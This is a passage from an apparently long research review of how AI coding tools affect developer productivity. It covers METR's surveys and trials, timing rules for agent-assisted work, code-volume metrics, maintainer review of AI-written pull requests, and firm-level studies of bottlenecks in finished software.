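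The developers may have kept their original belief, since their estimate moved only from 24% to 20%. A developer who spends two hours on a bug with AI can easily suppose that it would have taken two and a half hours without it, and never finds out whether that's true. Kosch and colleagues suggest that people also pay more attention to evidence that fits their expectations. Someone who got an easy puzzle just after a mistake could take it as a sign that the AI was adapting, and forget the mistakes that weren't followed by an easy puzzle.

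Some of METR's developers said work felt easier with AI, which might also make it feel faster. But this can't be the whole explanation for people's optimism. In *Developers' Experience with Generative AI* (Brandebusemeyer, Schimmer and Arnrich, 2025), developers at the software company SAP reported both higher productivity and higher mental load when they used AI in their everyday work. In separate test sessions, the developers rated their workload straight after each task, and these ratings broadly agreed with their recorded behaviour. People may be better at judging a task they have just finished than at comparing months of work with an alternative they never saw.

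Another possibility is that people forget how long it takes to use AI. Yu, Cheng and colleagues (2026), in *The efficiency-gain illusion*, tested this with small tasks such as naming five Olympic medallists. One group predicted how long the tasks would take, and others did them with or without a chatbot:

| | By hand | With AI | Time saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Predicted | 99 seconds | 43 seconds | 56 seconds |
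| Actual | 94 seconds | 86 seconds | 7.5 seconds |

People predicted their own speed well but underestimated the time they would need with AI by half. Writing the prompt alone took 49 seconds on average, longer than they had expected the whole task to take. On the easier tasks, AI made them 10 seconds slower. Programming tasks are much longer, so the time spent on prompts is less likely to cancel out the time AI saves, but developers also have to wait for AI output and check it.

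Using AI did not correct the mistake. In another experiment, Yu and colleagues had some people do two tasks with AI and others do them by hand. Those who had used AI were more inclined afterwards to believe it was faster. They also chose it for 44.5% of later tasks, compared with 27.7% for the others.

People can overestimate AI's benefit even when the benefit is substantial. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (2026) describes a study by Fernandes and colleagues in which AI improved people's performance by about 3 points, but they overestimated their performance by about 4 points.

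### METR's survey of technical workers

From February to April 2026, METR surveyed 349 people about how AI affected their work. They included 129 academics and PhD students, 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 48 founders and managers. On average, they had been programming for 12 years and had used AI agents to program for seven months. Half regularly used Claude Code.

The median respondent said AI made them three times as fast. The median gain in the value of their work was between 1.4x and 2x, depending on the question. METR had expected a smaller gain in value than in speed because of Cadillac tasks.

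METR asked about value in three ways:

- how many months it would have taken, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's
- how many copies of the respondent, working without AI, their team would need to replace them
- what fraction of the value they would have produced without AI

Someone whose work is twice as valuable with AI should answer two months, about two copies and one half. METR expected slightly higher answers to the question about copies, since dividing work between people is inefficient, but did not clearly find this. It had meant the first and third questions to be equivalent, yet the answers differed noticeably. Respondents also disagreed about which version was the most intuitive. Asking only one of these questions would not have shown how much the answers depended on the wording.

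One question also covered other years. The median respondent put the value gain at 1.3x in March 2025 and 2x in March 2026, and expected 2.5x in March 2027. The 2025 figure is close to the 1.25x speed-up that developers in the early-2025 trial believed they had. METR sees this similarity as a sign that the survey captured what people typically believe. The similarity does not make 1.3x more likely to be correct, because the developers in the trial were wrong about their speed-up.

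METR also checked for careless or contradictory answers. It gave respondents points for problems such as reporting working time that added up to 150% or more, or reporting a gain in speed but a loss in value, and removed the 10 of the original 359 who had too many points. Most of the main results did not depend on the cutoff, but the median gain in speed could change with it.

The three measures of value were moderately correlated, so people weren't answering at random. But someone who wrongly believes that AI has doubled their output can overstate its value on all three. Respondents may also have guessed that METR would compare their answers and made them consistent.

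### Who answered the survey

METR found respondents through GitHub, academic directories, the social network X, and its own staff and their contacts. It paid about 70% of them an average of $200. About 2% of the people it emailed took part.

With so few replies, a small group can strongly influence the results. Suppose METR emails 1,000 people, of whom 100 are very enthusiastic about AI. If 10% of the enthusiasts and about 1% of the others reply, METR gets ten answers from each group. The response rate is 2%, and enthusiasts make up half of the replies but a tenth of the people emailed. Committed sceptics could be just as keen to reply, so the direction of the bias is uncertain. METR warns that people who finish such a survey may have thought about the subject unusually hard or have unusual views on it.

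METR's own staff reported smaller value gains than any other group it examined. They knew about the early-2025 trial, which may have made their estimates more accurate or led them to overcorrect. They may also do different work, or have fewer opportunities to switch to tasks that suit AI. METR leans weakly towards the first explanation. Another possible explanation is that staff were much more likely to respond than people emailed by a stranger, so enthusiasts dominated their answers less.

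METR also examined the seven people who answered 10x or more to at least two of the value questions. It could see public work by two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains. Two others made claims that did not fit METR's impression of what agents can do. One seemed to have agents doing an impressive amount of useful work, though METR thought this was better described as a gain in speed or quantity. METR had too little information about the other two.

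These seven answers have almost no effect on the medians, which would barely change if METR replaced every 10x with 3x. They would affect an average much more. METR could learn more about the typical answer by checking the work of people who reported 1.5x or 2x, although exaggeration would be harder to spot there.

The survey also asked what people would give up to keep their AI tools for a month. The median answer was 29% of their salary. If people earned exactly what they produced, this would mean they expected to produce 29% less without AI, a value gain of 1/0.71, or about 1.4x. That matches the lower end of the other answers.

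METR considers this weak evidence, partly because employers receive most of the benefit when workers produce more. People might also pay to keep a tool just because it makes work more pleasant. The answers varied widely, with some people offering more than their whole wage. METR also had to use an AI model to estimate salaries from people's employers and locations. The question was hypothetical, so nobody risked losing anything. METR suggests that a future survey could actually take away some people's AI access for a month and ask employers what they would give up.

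### Correcting the survey with the earlier gap

It is tempting to adjust these figures by the error in METR's early-2025 trial. The developers believed that tasks took 0.80 times as long with AI, when they took 1.19 times as long. One correction is to subtract the difference of 39 percentage points from the time people say they save. Another is to divide their speed-up factor by 1.19/0.80, or about 1.49. Both corrections fit the original trial perfectly, but they give different results for the survey, even if we treat gains in value like gains in speed:

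| Reported gain | Subtracting 39 points | Dividing by 1.49 |
|---|---|---|
| 3x (speed) | 1.38x | 2.02x |
| 2x (value, highest median) | 1.12x | 1.34x |
| 1.4x (value, lowest median) | 0.91x | 0.94x |

The measured slowdown was also uncertain. If its true size was between 2% and 39%, dividing would reduce the 3x to between about 1.7x and 2.4x.

There is little reason to prefer either method. The only study METR knows of that compared a survey with a field experiment for the same people and the same measure is its own trial of 16 developers, who used early-2025 tools on large projects they knew very well. The error will shrink as the tools improve if people tend to say that AI saves them a fifth of their time regardless of the actual saving, but it will grow if their expectations rise faster than the tools improve. Some respondents may already have lowered their answers because they had read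 about the trial.

The gap is a good reason to doubt the size of the reported gains, but we can't use it to work out how much to subtract from them. For that, researchers would need to measure AI's effect on a group of current users and then ask the same people how large they thought it was.

### Surveys as a complement to trials

In METR's follow-up trial in late 2025, the estimated speed-up was 1.22x for returning developers and 1.04x for new ones, far below the survey's 3x. The true figure could well lie in between, since the trial probably missed the people and tasks with the largest gains, and survey respondents probably exaggerated theirs. But the trial and the survey also differ in the kinds of work, the date and much else, so their results aren't reliable lower and upper bounds.

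*Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (2026), a review of studies of AI coding assistants, also found that positive results were most common when studies relied on people's perceptions, while objective measures gave more neutral and negative results. Part of the difference may come from how survey questions are worded. If a survey asks people whether they agree that AI makes them faster, those it slowed down can only disagree, as would those it didn't affect.

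Some of the difference could also come from improvements in AI. METR points out that most of the relevant experiments other than its own took place in 2024 or earlier, while most of the surveys date from 2025 or later, when AI could do much more by itself.

Self-reported gains are sometimes small. In *Beyond the Commit* (2026), a study of 2,898 engineers, 86% were satisfied with GitHub Copilot, but about 60% reported saving less than an hour, so satisfaction would have been a poor measure of reported time savings.

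People may also fail to notice how AI changes their work. *Evolving with AI* (Sergeyuk, Huang and colleagues, 2026) analysed two years of activity logs from 800 developers, half of whom used AI. The AI users wrote much more code but also deleted much more, and switched between contexts more often. In a separate survey of 62 developers, people reported higher productivity but little other change. Since the logs and the survey covered different people, the comparison doesn't show that any individual was mistaken.

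Despite these faults, surveys are cheap and can cover many kinds of work. They can also include developers who refuse to join trials because they don't want to give up AI. AI companies can easily survey their own staff, as some already do, to learn about work that outsiders can't observe. Researchers can also use surveys to find out what people use AI for and where it fails. Rough answers may be good enough for these purposes, but they are much less useful for deciding whether AI has made a company's researchers 1.2 or 2 times as productive.

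METR's main advice to AI companies is to define carefully what they want to measure and to ask about value instead of speed. It also recommends asking managers or staff who study productivity, because they may give less biased answers than the people using the tools. This is plausible for managers who see what a team finishes and how that has changed. But in the early-2025 trial, economists and machine-learning experts who weren't doing the work gave less accurate estimates than the developers who were.

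METR would also shorten its survey, because many respondents found it tiring, and repeat it with the same people. In 2027 it could compare the gains they report with the 2.5x they predicted. A close match would be limited evidence that the predictions were accurate, since the developers in the first trial also ended up believing roughly what they had forecast.

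## Measuring the time, quantity and quality of AI-assisted work

Researchers can time people's work, count what they produce or ask an expert to judge it, rather than rely on people's impressions of their own productivity. These measures were easier to interpret when developers did one task at a time and typed all their code. Now a developer can do something else while an agent works, then submit code they did not write.

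### Timing work with an agent

Suppose a developer has a bug that would take 90 minutes to fix by hand. They spend 10 minutes writing instructions for an agent, which then runs for an hour. During that hour they do 45 minutes of work on another task and spend 15 minutes idly waiting. Then they come back and spend 20 minutes checking and correcting the agent's code. The time recorded for the bug depends on the timing rule:

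| Timing rule | Time recorded | Apparent change in completion time |
|---|---|---|
| Everything from start to finish | 90 minutes | 0% |
| Active work plus idle waiting | 45 minutes | −50% |
| Active work only | 30 minutes | −67% |

Timing the task from start to finish makes the agent look useless, because it includes 45 minutes in which the developer got other work done. Start-to-finish time is the right measure for a customer who is waiting for the fix, but it understates how much the developer can produce in a day. Counting only active work overstates it, because that leaves out the 15 idle minutes the developer lost by using the agent.

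Neither rule accounts properly for interruptions. If the developer keeps stopping to answer the agent, the other task will take longer. In a trial that randomises tasks, the developer may have to do that other task by hand. The agent's interruptions would then add to its time and make working without AI look slower than it is.

METR's first trial, by Becker and colleagues, counted only time spent actively working. This choice probably mattered little at the time, because developers spent only about 4% of their recorded time waiting for AI. One developer said he never waited more than about 20 seconds, though another used Twitter while waiting.

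By the second trial, some developers told METR that they had trouble reporting their time because they often worked on something unrelated while an agent ran. Screen recordings would not entirely solve this. A continuous recording of the developer in the example would last 90 minutes, and someone would have to watch it and decide which minutes belonged to which task.

For a pilot in November 2026, METR gave each participant eight hours of "active human time" on a fixed task. A budget like this limits only the time people spend actively working, so researchers have to decide separately how long agents may run unattended.

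### Running several agents at once

Suppose the developer has three such bugs, which would take 270 minutes to fix by hand. If they wait for each agent to finish before starting the next bug, the work still takes 270 minutes. But they could write all three sets of instructions in the first half hour and check each result when it is ready. The first agent would finish after 70 minutes, and the developer would finish the last check after 130, a speed-up factor of 2.1.

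Timing each bug separately would hide this gain. The bugs take 90, 100 and 110 minutes from start to finish, on average 11% longer than by hand. Counting only active work gives 30 minutes per bug, a speedup factor of 3, which is too high because it leaves out the developer's 40 idle minutes. Working on more bugs at once could fill that time and bring the true factor closer to 3, as long as the developer could keep track of them all.

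A trial that has people finish one task before starting another would measure no gain from working on several at once. METR let developers work on several tasks at once, but its design made this harder. It randomly barred AI from about half of the tasks, so a developer with three bugs could, on average, give only one or two of them to agents. METR had also asked for tasks of two hours or less, which leaves less for an agent to do alone. Amy Deng of METR suggests that future trials let people work on several tasks together, or give them larger tasks that several agents can share.

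### Lines of code, commits and pull requests

Lines of code were a poor measure of productivity long before AI, since a good programmer can often solve a problem with fewer of them. Before AI, though, writing more lines at least took more effort. *Measuring What Matters in the Age of AI* (2026) points out that using counts of commits (saved sets of changes) and pull requests also means assuming that each one reflects human effort. The records usually don't show whether a person or a tool wrote the code. They also leave out reviewing, design and mentoring, which may take up more of a developer's day once AI writes the code.

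METR's first trial shows that line counts can be misleading. In a July 2026 note, METR researcher Thomas Kwa estimated that 10 of the trial's developers added 1.83 times as many lines of code per task when they could use AI (95% confidence interval 1.22 to 2.57), though he calls the central estimate "sketchy". Becker and colleagues instead divided the lines by the time developers had forecast for each task and found 47% more code with AI, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.16).

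The tasks took 19% longer with AI. If METR had measured lines per hour instead, it would have found a gain of roughly 24% using the smaller estimate (1.47 / 1.19) or 54% using Kwa's (1.83 / 1.19).

Some of the extra code may have been useful. One developer said that without AI he probably wouldn't have put so much effort into getting the project's Python tools right. But AI can also add lines without adding anything a user would notice. *More Code, Less Reuse* (2026) compared pull requests by agents and people and found little difference on traditional code measures, but significantly more redundancy in the agents' code. An agent that writes a new function instead of calling an existing one adds lines and leaves the project with two functions to maintain. People also deleted more code, an average of about 26 lines per change compared with 17 for agents, and a count of added lines doesn't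 include deletions.

Developers can also raise their number of pull requests by splitting the same work into smaller ones. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (2026) looked for this at a firm that had told its developers to double their output. Splitting alone would have made pull requests smaller, but the median grew from 35 lines in early 2025 to 61 in April 2026, and the share with 10 lines or fewer fell from 31% to 22%. The number of files and commits in each pull request did not change.

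This is good evidence that splitting does not explain the increase, but it also means that a pull request at this firm in 2026 is not the same unit as one in 2025. We also can't infer from it how much more the developers achieved. The researchers suspect that AI may write wordier code, and say they cannot measure how much useful work the added lines do. The 26% gain that Cui and colleagues found with GitHub Copilot is easier to defend because people still decided when to open a pull request, whereas an agent can open one by itself.

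*How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) describes an organisation where AI-generated code grew from about four million lines a year to a projected fifteen million a month, a 45-fold increase. A practitioner there had no way to convert the lines into money, and thought of code volume as a warning sign, "like a canary in a coal mine". The code is unlikely to have become 45 times as valuable, but we can't tell from the line count whether its value rose by a factor of 1.1 or 10.

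### When the finished work differs in quality

Timing a task defined in advance avoids these problems with counting, but only if people finish it to the same standard. Suppose a developer takes 100 minutes to fix a bug without AI, including 30 minutes writing tests. With AI, they fix it in 80 minutes but write no tests. AI appears to save 20% of the time, but if the missing tests would take another 30 minutes, the complete job would take 10% longer with AI.

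A trial can also make the opposite error and understate the time saved. If the developer takes 100 minutes with or without AI, but with AI also produces extra tests that would have taken 30 minutes by hand, the trial would record no saving. The same work would have taken 130 minutes without AI, so the true saving is 23%. Either error could have affected METR's second trial, in which some developers said that the quality of their work depended on whether they used AI.

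In the first trial, the recorded times included corrections made after the projects' usual code review. Becker and colleagues found that these corrections took an average of 15 minutes with AI and 9 without, a difference that could be due to chance. Since the tasks took about two hours on average, six extra minutes can explain only a small part of the slowdown. Counting correction time is much better than ignoring quality, but it misses faults that reviewers overlook and someone has to fix later.

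Researchers who look for faults in AI-assisted work in company records can reach opposite conclusions depending on what they count. *Characterizing the Quality Profile of AI-Generated C++ in Production* (2026) found that AI-generated code failed to compile or pass automated checks about 1.3 times as often as human code. But developers reverted it (undid the change after accepting it) about 0.9 times as often. The checks may have caught most of the bad code, or people may have given AI the safer changes. The comparison wasn't randomised, so it can't separate these explanations.

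*Code churn*, the number of lines deleted relative to the number added in recent code, is even harder to interpret. *The Substrate Collapse* (2026) discusses an industry report in which churn rose dramatically. Developers might have been replacing AI code that failed, tidying up old code, or returning sooner to work they had never been happy with. According to the report, its measure cannot distinguish between these explanations, and only the first would reflect badly on AI.

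### Asking maintainers to review AI code

Many AI benchmarks, like the Copilot laboratory experiment, count a program as finished when it passes a set of automated tests. METR (2026) checked how well this agrees with the judgement of the people who run software projects. It used SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real problems from open-source projects, where an AI model's solution succeeds if it passes the project's tests.

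METR recruited four maintainers from three of the projects: scikit-learn, the documentation tool Sphinx and the testing tool pytest. They reviewed 296 AI-written pull requests for 95 problems, without knowing whether a person or an AI had written each one. The pull requests came from five models released between mid-2024 and late 2025.

The maintainers also reviewed 47 of the original human solutions, which the projects had already accepted, and approved only 68% of them. Reviewers disagree about what is good enough. To allow for this, METR divided the AI models' approval rates by 0.68, so a model with 34% approval would score 50%.

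Even after this adjustment, the maintainers would have rejected about half of the AI solutions that passed the tests. The models' success rate was on average 24 percentage points lower when based on maintainers' decisions than when based on test results, with a standard error of 2.7 points. Many rejections were for poor style or ignoring the project's conventions, but some solutions broke other code or did not solve the original problem.

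The comparison was unfair to the AI models because they had only one attempt, while human developers can usually revise their work after feedback. But METR also told the maintainers to ignore missing tests, which would often be a reason to reject a pull request. METR thinks better instructions could probably fix many of the problems, and does not claim that the models were incapable of meeting the maintainers' standards. The newest model it tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, so today's rejection rate may be much lower.

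A rejected solution can still save time if it is easy to repair. Suppose a task takes 100 minutes by hand, and a developer with an agent has code that passes the tests after 40. If half of these solutions need another hour of work and the handwritten ones need none, the average with AI is 70 minutes. Timing the work only until the tests pass would give a saving of 60% instead of 30%. If the repairs took only ten minutes each, the actual saving would be 55%, and the error would be small. METR did not measure how long repairs took, and suggests timing people and agents until they reach an acceptable solution.

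The results also make it a little less puzzling that AI slowed developers down in early 2025, even though the best models of the time could pass the tests for 40% to 52% of SWE-bench Verified problems by themselves. If maintainers would have rejected many of those solutions, developers had more left to do than one would expect from the scores.

### Estimating time saved from transcripts

Coding agents keep transcripts of what people ask for and what the agents do. These are much cheaper to collect than trial data, and collecting them doesn't require anyone to work without AI. Deng used 5,305 transcripts from January 2026 to estimate, for METR, that Claude Code made seven METR staff about 1.5 to 13 times as fast on the tasks they used it for.

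She divided each day into 10-minute windows and counted those in which the person had typed at least one message. Each window counted once, even if the person was using several agents. To estimate how long the work would have taken without AI, she had one AI model summarise each transcript and another, GPT-5, judge how long an experienced engineer with full context would need to produce the successful results. Failed requests, abandoned plans and time spent setting up agents counted as zero.

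The range of 1.5 to 13 allows for variation between days. The central estimates for the seven people were higher for those who ran more agents at once:

| Staff member | Average agents running | Hours a day with Claude Code | Time savings factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2.32 | 11.3 | 11.6 |
| B | 1.52 | 4.1 | 6.3 |
| C | 1.40 | 3.9 | 5.1 |
| D | 1.17 | 2.0 | 3.9 |
| E | 1.19 | 3.0 | 3.3 |
| F | 1.26 | 3.2 | 3.2 |
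| G | 1.05 | 1.3 | 2.1 |

Person A often had more than ten terminal sessions open, and wrote detailed plans so that agents could sometimes work alone for one to three hours or more. This fits the idea that trials in which people do one task at a time miss some of the gains from agents, but a sample of seven people is too small to show that running more agents caused the larger savings. People who ran more agents may also have given the extra ones less valuable work. Taken literally, A's figures imply that A and the agents did roughly 130 hours of an engineer's work every day.

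The timing rule also introduces errors. It counts a whole window when someone types one sentence and leaves the room, which makes the time saved look too small. If someone reads the agent's code for 25 minutes without typing, the rule may count none of that time, and the time saved then looks too large.

Deng checked the judge against 34 human estimates. Four staff members estimated times for 26 of their own transcripts, and another estimated eight from the resulting code and task descriptions. The judge's estimates were typically within a factor of two or three of the human estimates, and the two were closely correlated (0.83 on a log scale). But the correlation only shows that the judge gave longer estimates for tasks that people thought took longer. If it had doubled every estimate, the correlation would be just as high and the time savings factor would be twice as large.

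In most of the 34 cases, the judge gave a longer time than the person. It tended to count a task as successful if the user left without complaining, and it did not account for work that people undid in a later session. Several staff also estimated their own time savings for a few days, and every estimate was lower than the one from the transcripts. None of these comparisons tests the estimates against real times, because nobody did the tasks by hand.

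Deng treats the factors as a *soft upper bound* on uplift, partly because of the judge's errors and Cadillac tasks. The staff also tend to do tasks they specialise in, so without AI they would have needed less time than a general software engineer.

Most people also spend only part of the day with a coding agent. Deng gives the example of a researcher who codes with Claude Code for four hours and spends four hours in meetings. If AI makes the coding four times as fast and doesn't affect the meetings, the day's work would have taken 16 + 4 = 20 hours without AI. Dividing by the 8 hours worked gives an overall speedup factor of 2.5.

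Here "half the day" must mean half of the day *with* AI. If the researcher had spent four hours coding before AI, the same coding would now take one hour, and the old day's work would take five hours instead of eight, a factor of only 1.6. Transcripts record how people spend their time now, so estimates based on them give the larger factor.

The bound is soft because the true gain could exceed it if, for example, AI helps the researcher even more with work outside Claude Code, such as writing. Deng thinks this is unlikely for METR's staff. She suggests running the method alongside a randomised trial and comparing the two estimates. This would be the best way to find out whether a factor of 5 in the transcripts usually means an uplift of 4 or 1.2.

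### Combining results that use different measures

Pooling many studies would help show whether the errors in their imperfect measures cancel out, but this is difficult because the studies use so many different measures. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* reviews 45 studies of AI coding assistants, which used 187 different measures of productivity or related outcomes, with a median of about five per study.

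Even studies of the same outcome often can't be combined. Some researchers timed tasks directly, some asked people to rate whether they had become faster, and others used interviews. One study might measure the time until a pull request is approved, and another the time until it is merged, which can be much longer. The reviewers concluded that they could usually compare the direction of such results but not their size, and that a meta-analysis was not feasible.

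The meta-analysis by Maier and colleagues uses effect sizes to put such results on a common scale, but an increase in lines of code still doesn't measure time saved.

Counting how many results are positive, negative or neutral leaves out the size and precision of each estimate. The reviewers classed 63% of 167 results as positive, 10% as negative and most of the rest as neutral. A saving of 2% and one of 50% could both count as positive, and a small trial could produce a neutral result because it was too imprecise to detect a gain. Some studies also contributed several results, so they counted more than once. The share of positive results was 71% for people's perceptions and 55% for objective measures, so the overall figure depends partly on how many of the results came from surveys.

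The studies rarely reported enough about their circumstances to explain why they disagreed. In the 27 studies that explicitly examined productivity, the reviewers found 44 factors that researchers had linked to their results, such as experience with AI or task difficulty. Only six factors appeared in more than one study, and 21 appeared only in METR's first trial.

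## Why more code does not mean as much more finished software

Customers can't use new code until someone has reviewed it, tested it and put it into a release. If AI speeds up only the writing, these later stages limit how much more software a company can finish.

Suppose a company can write 10 changes a week, review 12, test 15 and release 20. It finishes 10 a week, because writing is the slowest stage, or *bottleneck*. The company then gives its developers an AI agent that doubles the number of changes they can write, and later it automates much of its review:

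| Changes a week | Before AI | AI writes code | AI also reviews |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Review | 12 | 12 | 30 |
| Testing | 15 | 15 | 15 |
| Release | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| **Finished** | **10** | **12** | **15** |

Doubling the code written raises finished work by only 20%, because review is now the bottleneck. The review queue grows by eight changes a week, so after six weeks it contains 48, and a new change waits four weeks for a reviewer. Automating review helps until testing becomes the bottleneck.

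This example assumes that people can't move between stages, although most developers both write and review code. Suppose instead that each change takes 10 hours of work: six to write, two to review, and two to test and release. If AI halves the writing time and people move to where they are needed, a change takes seven hours and the team finishes 43% more. If AI-written code takes an extra hour to review, the gain falls to 25%. Even if writing then took no time, the remaining five hours would limit the team to twice its original output.

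### Firms that adopted AI at different times

Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, looked for this gap between code and finished work at 718 firms. Their data covered January 2021 to March 2026 and came from Jellyfish, which sells software for tracking engineering teams.

Chen and Stratton compared changes in output, as in a randomised trial, but the firms chose when to adopt AI. Economists call this method *difference-in-differences*. Suppose one firm adopts agents in June and its monthly output rises from 100 features to 130, while the output of a firm that has not yet adopted them rises from 100 to 115. The estimated effect is the difference between the two increases, 30 − 15 = 15 features.

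The estimate is correct only if the first firm's output would also have risen by 15 without agents. The customer-support study relied on the same assumption, known as *parallel trends*. The assumption would fail if firms tended to buy agents just after raising money to expand. Researchers can check whether the firms' output followed similar trends before adoption, but not whether it would have continued to do so without agents.

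Chen and Stratton argue that when a firm adopts AI depends partly on how long its security checks, legal approval and small pilots take, a delay that plausibly has little to do with how fast the firm is growing. This argument is more convincing for firms that adopted a few months apart than for firms that never adopted.

After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. The effects of earlier AI assistants were smaller, at 12%, 9% and 5%, and only the 9% rise in commits was statistically significant.

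Chen and Stratton measured finished work by counting the tasks that firms marked as resolved in programs such as Jira once the code was in use. They also counted *epics*, which are whole projects or features. Neither count rose significantly, and for agents the data rule out an increase of more than 12%. An increase of 10% is possible, but even that would be less than half the rise in pull requests.

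Firms might have started putting more work into each task, which would hide a gain. Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each task would take an engineer, and found no change in the average. Few employees may have used the agents, which would make all the estimates smaller but wouldn't explain why finished work rose less than code.

Code review is a better explanation. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and had more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers therefore had more changes to read and more work to do on each one, like the team in the example that needed an extra hour.

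A simpler comparison of Jellyfish's customers gives a more favourable result. Arcolano's *Are AI coding tools making companies more productive?* reports that the companies using AI most needed 25% less working time per epic than those using it least. But the companies using AI most may have been faster before they had it. Chen and Stratton's method removes such lasting differences, so their result is better evidence of what AI changed.

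### From lines of code to downloads

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) followed more than 100,000 developers who worked on public GitHub projects. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from exactly one year earlier, because developers in the same year who appeared not to use AI might have been using it privately.

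The table shows how much the average developer's output had risen 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. The last column adds the effects of autocomplete, agents that a developer supervises, and agents that work alone:

| Output | Autocomplete | Supervised agents | All three types of tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% | +1,630% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% | +180% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% | +150% |
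| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% | +50% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% | +30% |

The last column adds results for people who adopted autocomplete in 2022 to results for people who adopted agents in 2025, so it doesn't describe any actual group of developers. But within each of the first two columns, the gains also shrink as code gets closer to release.

Part of the drop may come from a change in which developers are counted. Demirer and colleagues measured percentage changes from each developer's earlier output, so they had to leave out anyone who had published no releases in the weeks before adoption. They estimated the effect on commits from about 17,300 Claude Code adopters, but the effect on releases from only 2,800. This exclusion meant they missed people who published their first release with AI's help.

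The percentages also give every developer equal weight, however little they produced before. With supervised agents, commits rose by 217% for the least active quarter of developers and 62% for the most active quarter, so total output rose by less than the average percentage.

People may also adopt a new tool just as they start a busy period. To test for this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, a software-packaging tool without AI. These developers' commits were still up 23% months later. Among developers who adopted GitHub Pro, a paid subscription without AI features, the effect faded. Busy periods therefore can't explain a rise of 109%, but they could account for a good part of a smaller one.

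Demirer and colleagues then used the autocomplete results to estimate how much of a gain survives each stage. If one stage's output rises by a factor of A, their formula for the next stage is:

factor at next stage = (0.75 × A⁻³ + 0.25)^(−1/3)

The exponents come from an estimated elasticity of substitution of 0.25, which means that extra code is a poor substitute for the human work of the next stage. The formula gives:

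| Rise in code | After one stage | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | +43% | +25% | +17% |
| 10 times | +59% | +32% | +20% |

Writing ten times as much code is hardly better than writing twice as much. Even unlimited code would raise the next stage's output by only 59%.

The formula fits the autocomplete results closely, but Demirer and colleagues chose two numbers to match only five results. They also assumed that people put the same effort into the later stages as before, so the formula can't show how much a team would gain by moving people from writing to reviewing. Supervised agents raised commits and pull requests by more than the formula predicts, probably because they also help with the later stages.

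More releases did not bring more use. New iPhone apps rose from 30,000–50,000 a month to about 100,000 by April 2026, but the total number of ratings each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly the same. The share of these apps with fewer than ten ratings grew from about 79% to 86%. Downloads of new Android apps were also flat, and downloads of new Chrome extensions kept falling.

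The extra apps may be poor, or people may have no more time to find and try new ones. Demirer and colleagues can't tell which. Their data also leave out software that companies write for their own use, which can't be meaningfully measured by downloads.

### An order to double output

In June 2025, the technology chief of a mid-sized software company told its developers to use AI to double their productivity within a year, measured by merged pull requests per engineer. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* follows 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026. In early 2025, they each opened an average of 21.2 pull requests a month. In April 2026, the tenth month after the order, they each opened an average of 44.3, or 2.09 times as many.

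AI may have caused only part of this increase. The researchers compared how each developer's output changed after they started using AI with how it changed for colleagues whose AI use stayed the same. Their main estimate is that AI, at April 2026 levels of use, multiplied output by 1.46. The rest of the increase came in early 2026 and affected everyone, including people with no recorded AI use. AI may have caused some of that too, because about a third of those people had opened at least one pull request that the company labelled as AI-written. The researchers therefore estimate that AI multiplied output by between about 1.5 and 2.09.

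The true gain could be smaller than the lower figure. When a benefit grows over time, developers who adopted early are still improving when others adopt, which makes them a poor comparison group. Two methods that avoid using them gave average gains of only 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. But these methods have a small comparison group, because few people were still working without AI by 2026.

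Ordering developers to produce more pull requests makes the count harder to interpret, because they can raise it by splitting their work, choosing easy tasks or working longer hours. This is an example of *Goodhart's law*, the principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

If everyone responded to the order by opening 10% more pull requests for the same work, comparing colleagues would remove the effect, but not if the people keenest to meet the target adopted AI and changed their habits at the same time. AI also makes it easier to inflate the count with tasks such as trivial fixes that an agent can make in two minutes, and these would add to AI's measured benefit.

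The researchers found little sign of such behaviour. Output barely changed when the order came, and rose only as each developer started using AI and then used it more. Pull requests also grew larger instead of smaller. At April 2026 levels of use, new features had risen to 2.1 times their earlier level and bug fixes to 2.6 times, compared with 1.9 times for routine maintenance. Extra working days explained at most a fifth of the gain. But the researchers had no records of completed tasks, so the doubling is compatible with Chen and Stratton's finding that finished work rose little.

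The target also left out the work of reviewing. The number of pull requests at the company rose by a factor of 3.1, while the number of reviewers rose by a factor of 1.5, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. The share of pull requests reviewed by at least one person fell from 89% to 68%, and the share on which a reviewer wrote a comment fell from 39% to 21%. The share with an automated review rose from 19% to 84%. A developer judged by merged pull requests has little reason to spend time reviewing a colleague's code, though overloaded reviewers might have reviewed less thoroughly even without the target.

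After the first human review, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to be merged or closed than similar-sized ones by the same person. Before the surge, the slowest tenth of merged changes that received written comments took more than about 63 hours from start to finish. That threshold peaked at about 114 hours and was still about 73 hours in 2026. The company kept up mainly by sending fewer changes through this kind of review.

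The share of changes that developers later reverted did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden collapse in quality. But there were three times as many changes, so a steady share still means many more reversals. Developers also have to notice a fault before they can revert the change, which may take longer when fewer people read the code.

### Early adopters at Microsoft

Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026), in *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, studied Microsoft's early 2026 introduction of Claude Code and GitHub Copilot CLI, agents that developers run by typing commands in a terminal. Many of Microsoft's engineers already had Copilot in their code editors, so the study estimates the effect of adding these agents to existing AI tools.

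Engineers chose whether to use the agents. For those who used one in the week of 5 January, Murphy-Hill and colleagues used a *synthetic control* to predict how many pull requests they would have merged without it. The prediction was based on the output of ten groups of colleagues who never used either tool, and on how closely the adopters' output had followed that of these groups over the previous 15 months. Over the next four months, the adopters merged 24% more pull requests than predicted, with a 95% interval of 14.5% to 33.7%.

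The prediction accounts for adopters who were always more productive and for events that affected the whole company. Murphy-Hill and colleagues also repeated the calculation as if the agents had arrived in October 2025. They found a change of −1.1%, with an interval that included zero, so the adopters had not already been pulling ahead.

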